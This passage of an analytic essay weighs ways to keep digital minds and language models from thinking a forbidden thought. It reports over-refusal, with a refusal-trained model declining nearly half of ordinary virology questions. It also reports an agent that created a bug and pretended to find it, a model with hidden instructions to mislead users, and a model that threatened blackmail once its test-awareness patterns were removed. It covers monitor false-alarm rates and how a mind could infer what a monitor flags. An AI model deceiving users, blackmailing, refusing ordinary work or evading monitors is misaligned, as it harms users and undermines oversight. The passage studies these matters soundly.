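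A brain emulation would keep having this problem, because it would keep learning as people do. One news report about an outbreak could teach it about the pathogen again. The overseer would have to censor what it reads or keep repeating the deletion. Even that might not be enough, because the mind could work out what was deleted. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that models may rebuild a dangerous ability by combining harmless knowledge they still have.

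Deleting an idea from a digital mind can also change its behavior in ways that are hard to predict. In one staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive and never did. Its patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional" suggested that it had noticed the test. When Anthropic removed those patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

A cleaner method may be possible for minds not yet trained. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to train a network so that knowledge of a subject gathers in one part, which engineers can later remove. They can offer the full version to trusted users, such as medical researchers, and the reduced one to everybody else. The tests used small models and removed knowledge of Spanish or of Wikipedia's biology articles, so it is still unclear how well this would work for dangerous knowledge. It also wouldn't help with an emulation,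 because the original brain has already stored its knowledge in its own way.

### Switching off the self-checking

This remedy removes the search for the concept but leaves the concept in place. It helps only if the search causes the thought to return. That causal claim is the most doubtful step in Wegner's theory for people, and there is some evidence against it for Claude.

After a ban, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted with words such as "damn" far less often than the assistant did, which may mean that it checked itself less. The forbidden concept still appeared on nearly every trial, so less checking apparently didn't keep it away. This isn't conclusive, because both versions were so close to 100 percent that the measure could have missed a difference in how strong the thoughts were.

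Mann and colleagues suggest editing only the few attention heads that do the most to make a forbidden word more likely. They didn't test what else a model would lose if engineers changed those heads permanently.

If the edit worked, the public health mind would stop noticing its lapses. It might start with a question about storing vaccines, drift into forbidden details about the pathogen, and carry on. The dieter at least notices when he thinks about cake again and can go back to the bus timetable.

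An engineer would also need to leave other kinds of self-checking intact. When Claude plays a character, Gurnee and colleagues often find "fictional" and "disclaimer" among its unspoken words, as if it were keeping track of playing a part. Nobody knows whether the same components produce these words and "damn". If they do, an edit meant to remove the rebound could also make the mind worse at telling a role from its own views.

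### Moving the check outside

An overseer could do the checking with a separate program and keep the results from the mind. The program's representation of the pathogen would be outside the mind, so it couldn't prime anything there. But without the results, the check couldn't help the mind change the subject. It could only block an answer or alert a human.

The program could instead send a neutral signal, such as "think about something else", which might restart the search for distractions without naming the pathogen. But the mind would probably soon work out which topic triggered the signal, and then it would have a reason to start checking itself again.

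False alarms are a bigger problem when the forbidden thought is rare. Gurnee and colleagues built a simple detector for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. Another method had flagged 198 of about 94,000 points in a set of transcripts. The detector scored a flagged point higher than an unflagged one about 85 percent of the time.

Suppose the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. A threshold low enough to catch 80 percent of the flagged points would also catch about 26 percent of the others. The overseer would get about 158 correct alarms and 24,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 155 would be right. A serious detector should do much better, since this one used only two words and was meant as a demonstration. Some of the false alarms might also be real, since the other method could be wrong. Gurnee and colleagues think such readings are useful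 for monitoring but don't consider them sufficient.

A mind might think of the pathogen in order to refuse a dangerous request, as Claude seems to use the thought of "France" to avoid saying the word. Even a perfect detector of thoughts about the pathogen would then flag the refusal as well as the offence. To tell them apart, the overseer would need to detect what the mind was doing with the thought, which is much harder.

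The mind also loses privacy and control. A program that can look for one pathogen can look for anything else, and the overseer could have it look for political opinions too without the mind finding out. A mind that checks itself at least knows what it is trying to avoid.

### Adding capacity

A digital mind with enough spare capacity could keep searching for distractions no matter how busy it was. Adding that capacity is the least intrusive of the edits because it doesn't remove knowledge or self-checking.

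It is hard to know what kind of capacity would help. When Claude had to concentrate on two unrelated subjects at once, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, the subjects hardly interfered with each other. Both appeared at the same word about as often as chance would predict. But a calculation tended to push out other concepts while Claude worked on it. More room for ideas might therefore do little for a mind occupied mainly with calculation.

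Making the whole model bigger isn't an obvious solution either, because the rebound didn't shrink steadily with size in the tests by Mann and colleagues. The smaller models showed only a brief rise in the chance of a forbidden word, mid-sized models showed a stronger and longer one, and GPT-OSS-20B, one of the largest, showed hardly any. However, these tests are a poor guide to what happens under load.

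An emulation, unlike a person, could be run faster to give it more time to think. At ten times the speed of a human brain, it would have the equivalent of ten minutes to answer a question that was due in one. This would remove time pressure without changing how the mind works, although it wouldn't let the mind hold more in memory at once. The faster computing would cost more, and an overseer paying for spare time might be tempted to fill it with more questions. During an outbreak, the public health mind would be busiest when people were asking most about the pathogen.

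Extra capacity also doesn't reduce rebound after the ban ends, because the monitoring process has been running throughout the ban. Some experiments on people suggest that suppressing one memory weakens others formed around the same time. If the same is true of digital minds, one that could suppress a thought all day might remember less of what happened that day.

### Giving the mind something else to do

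The overseer could tell the mind to help people prevent, diagnose and treat disease, without mentioning the pathogen. This resembles telling someone to think of a red Volkswagen. The overseer could also call weapons irrelevant to the job, since calling a concept irrelevant kept it out of Claude's unspoken words better than banning it did. Either change would take little effort and be easy to reverse.

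But a mind that treats weapons as irrelevant may fail to notice that a question about "prevention" is really about making a weapon. Deciding what is relevant can also take a lot of work. Ramnauth and Scassellati compare this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's imaginary robots, which have to work out which facts matter before they can act sensibly. If the mind has to ask whether each thought is relevant, it is checking itself again.

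Training might make a positive goal more automatic. Gurnee and colleagues tried to shape Claude's silent thoughts by changing what it would say if asked to reflect, a method they call *counterfactual reflection training*. They interrupted ten thousand partly finished tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote answers with the help of Anthropic's principles for Claude, and they then trained it to give such answers without seeing the principles. They didn't train it to do the tasks differently, and nobody asked it to reflect during the tests.

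In the first test, Claude had to summarise the work of an agent that had created a software bug and pretended to find it. Claude's average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In the second, Claude had hidden instructions to mislead users, and its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" also became more common among its unspoken words.

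To see whether those thoughts mattered, Gurnee and colleagues removed the patterns for them. In the first test, the trained model's dishonesty rose back to 0.22 while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25, so nearly all of the improvement depended on the new thoughts. In the second test, the trained model's dishonesty rose to 0.23, but the untrained model's also rose, from 0.38 to 0.48. The gap between the two models shrank by only about a quarter, so most of that improvement must have come from something else.

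This is good evidence that training can add useful silent thoughts. Nobody has shown that it can remove an unwanted one, and careless training could add one. If the public health mind learned to reflect "I must not think about this pathogen", the same mechanism might make it think about the pathogen during its ordinary work. A reflection about keeping patients safe would avoid that problem. The tests used one small model, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know how far the method generalises.

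### Regulating what the mind does

The last remedy lets the mind think about the pathogen but forbids it to help anyone misuse the pathogen. Thinking about the pathogen is then no longer a lapse, so the mind has no reason to watch for such thoughts. It can also use everything it knows to decide whether a request is dangerous.

The last two rows of Lee and colleagues' table show why this knowledge helps. A model trained only to refuse turned down nearly half of the ordinary virology questions. Their method also teaches the model the dangerous answers. During training, the model learns to give the dangerous answer after a special marker and to refuse without it. The company running the model leaves the marker out. A model trained this way wrongly refused 30 percent of the virology questions and answered more of them correctly than the refusal-only model did.

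The experimenters also tested whether the knowledge itself made the difference. Across 24 training runs, they varied the share of dangerous questions for which the model learned the correct answer, from 30 to 100 percent. Models that kept more dangerous knowledge were better at refusing dangerous questions while still answering ordinary ones. The correlation was moderate, at .54, but it is stronger evidence of causation than an ordinary correlation because the experimenters controlled what the models learned. A model that can work out the answer can presumably judge what it would reveal, while one that can't has to rely on alarming words in the question.

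This method is risky because the dangerous knowledge stays in the mind. In these tests, 6.9 percent of the answers to dangerous questions still contained usable detail, twice the share for the model trained only to refuse. The overseer also loses the chance to act on a bad intention before it leads to anything.

The mind can still misjudge who is asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that a model usually has to infer whether a request is legitimate from what the user writes. A vaccine researcher and someone pretending to be one may send the same message. The agency itself would have to check the researcher's identity, because editing the mind's thoughts can't supply that information.

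A rule about actions still requires some self-checking, since the mind has to watch what it says. Wegner would expect it to slip sometimes, especially when busy. But it would only have to check the answers it was about to give, and a stray thought between questions wouldn't break the rule.

### Who would agree to the edit?

Some minds might want a thought removed. A person who keeps picturing a fatal accident might want the image deleted from his emulation, and a virologist might prefer not to know how to start an epidemic. Consent is less convincing from a mind that is fined for every forbidden thought, because it may agree just to stop the fines. The original person could agree before the scan, but his emulation would live with the result, and he couldn't know which thoughts an overseer would want to remove ten years later.

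With a language model, it is hard even to know what counts as agreement. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then began its answer for it, picking the option it had said it liked less. "BUT" appeared strongly among its unspoken words, yet in 88 percent of cases it went on to argue for that option. When they began its answer with a factual error or an obviously wrong choice for someone else, it defended the opening only 3 percent of the time. The set-up is artificial, since Claude had to continue an answer it hadn't chosen. Still, a model that said "I agree to the deletion" could be holding back an objection. To find out, the overseer would have to read its thoughts, and the model might not have agreed to that either.

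Consent has to be given before the deletion, because afterwards the mind can't weigh what it has lost. If the overseer explained in general terms that the missing concept was a pathogen that might kill thousands of people, the mind could reasonably reply that it would have agreed, but it couldn't check whether the explanation was true. If the overseer had deleted the idea of a trade union and given the same explanation, the mind would have no better reason to object. Someone who still had the concept would need to check on the mind's behalf, so the overseer would have to let at least one other mind go on thinking about the concept.
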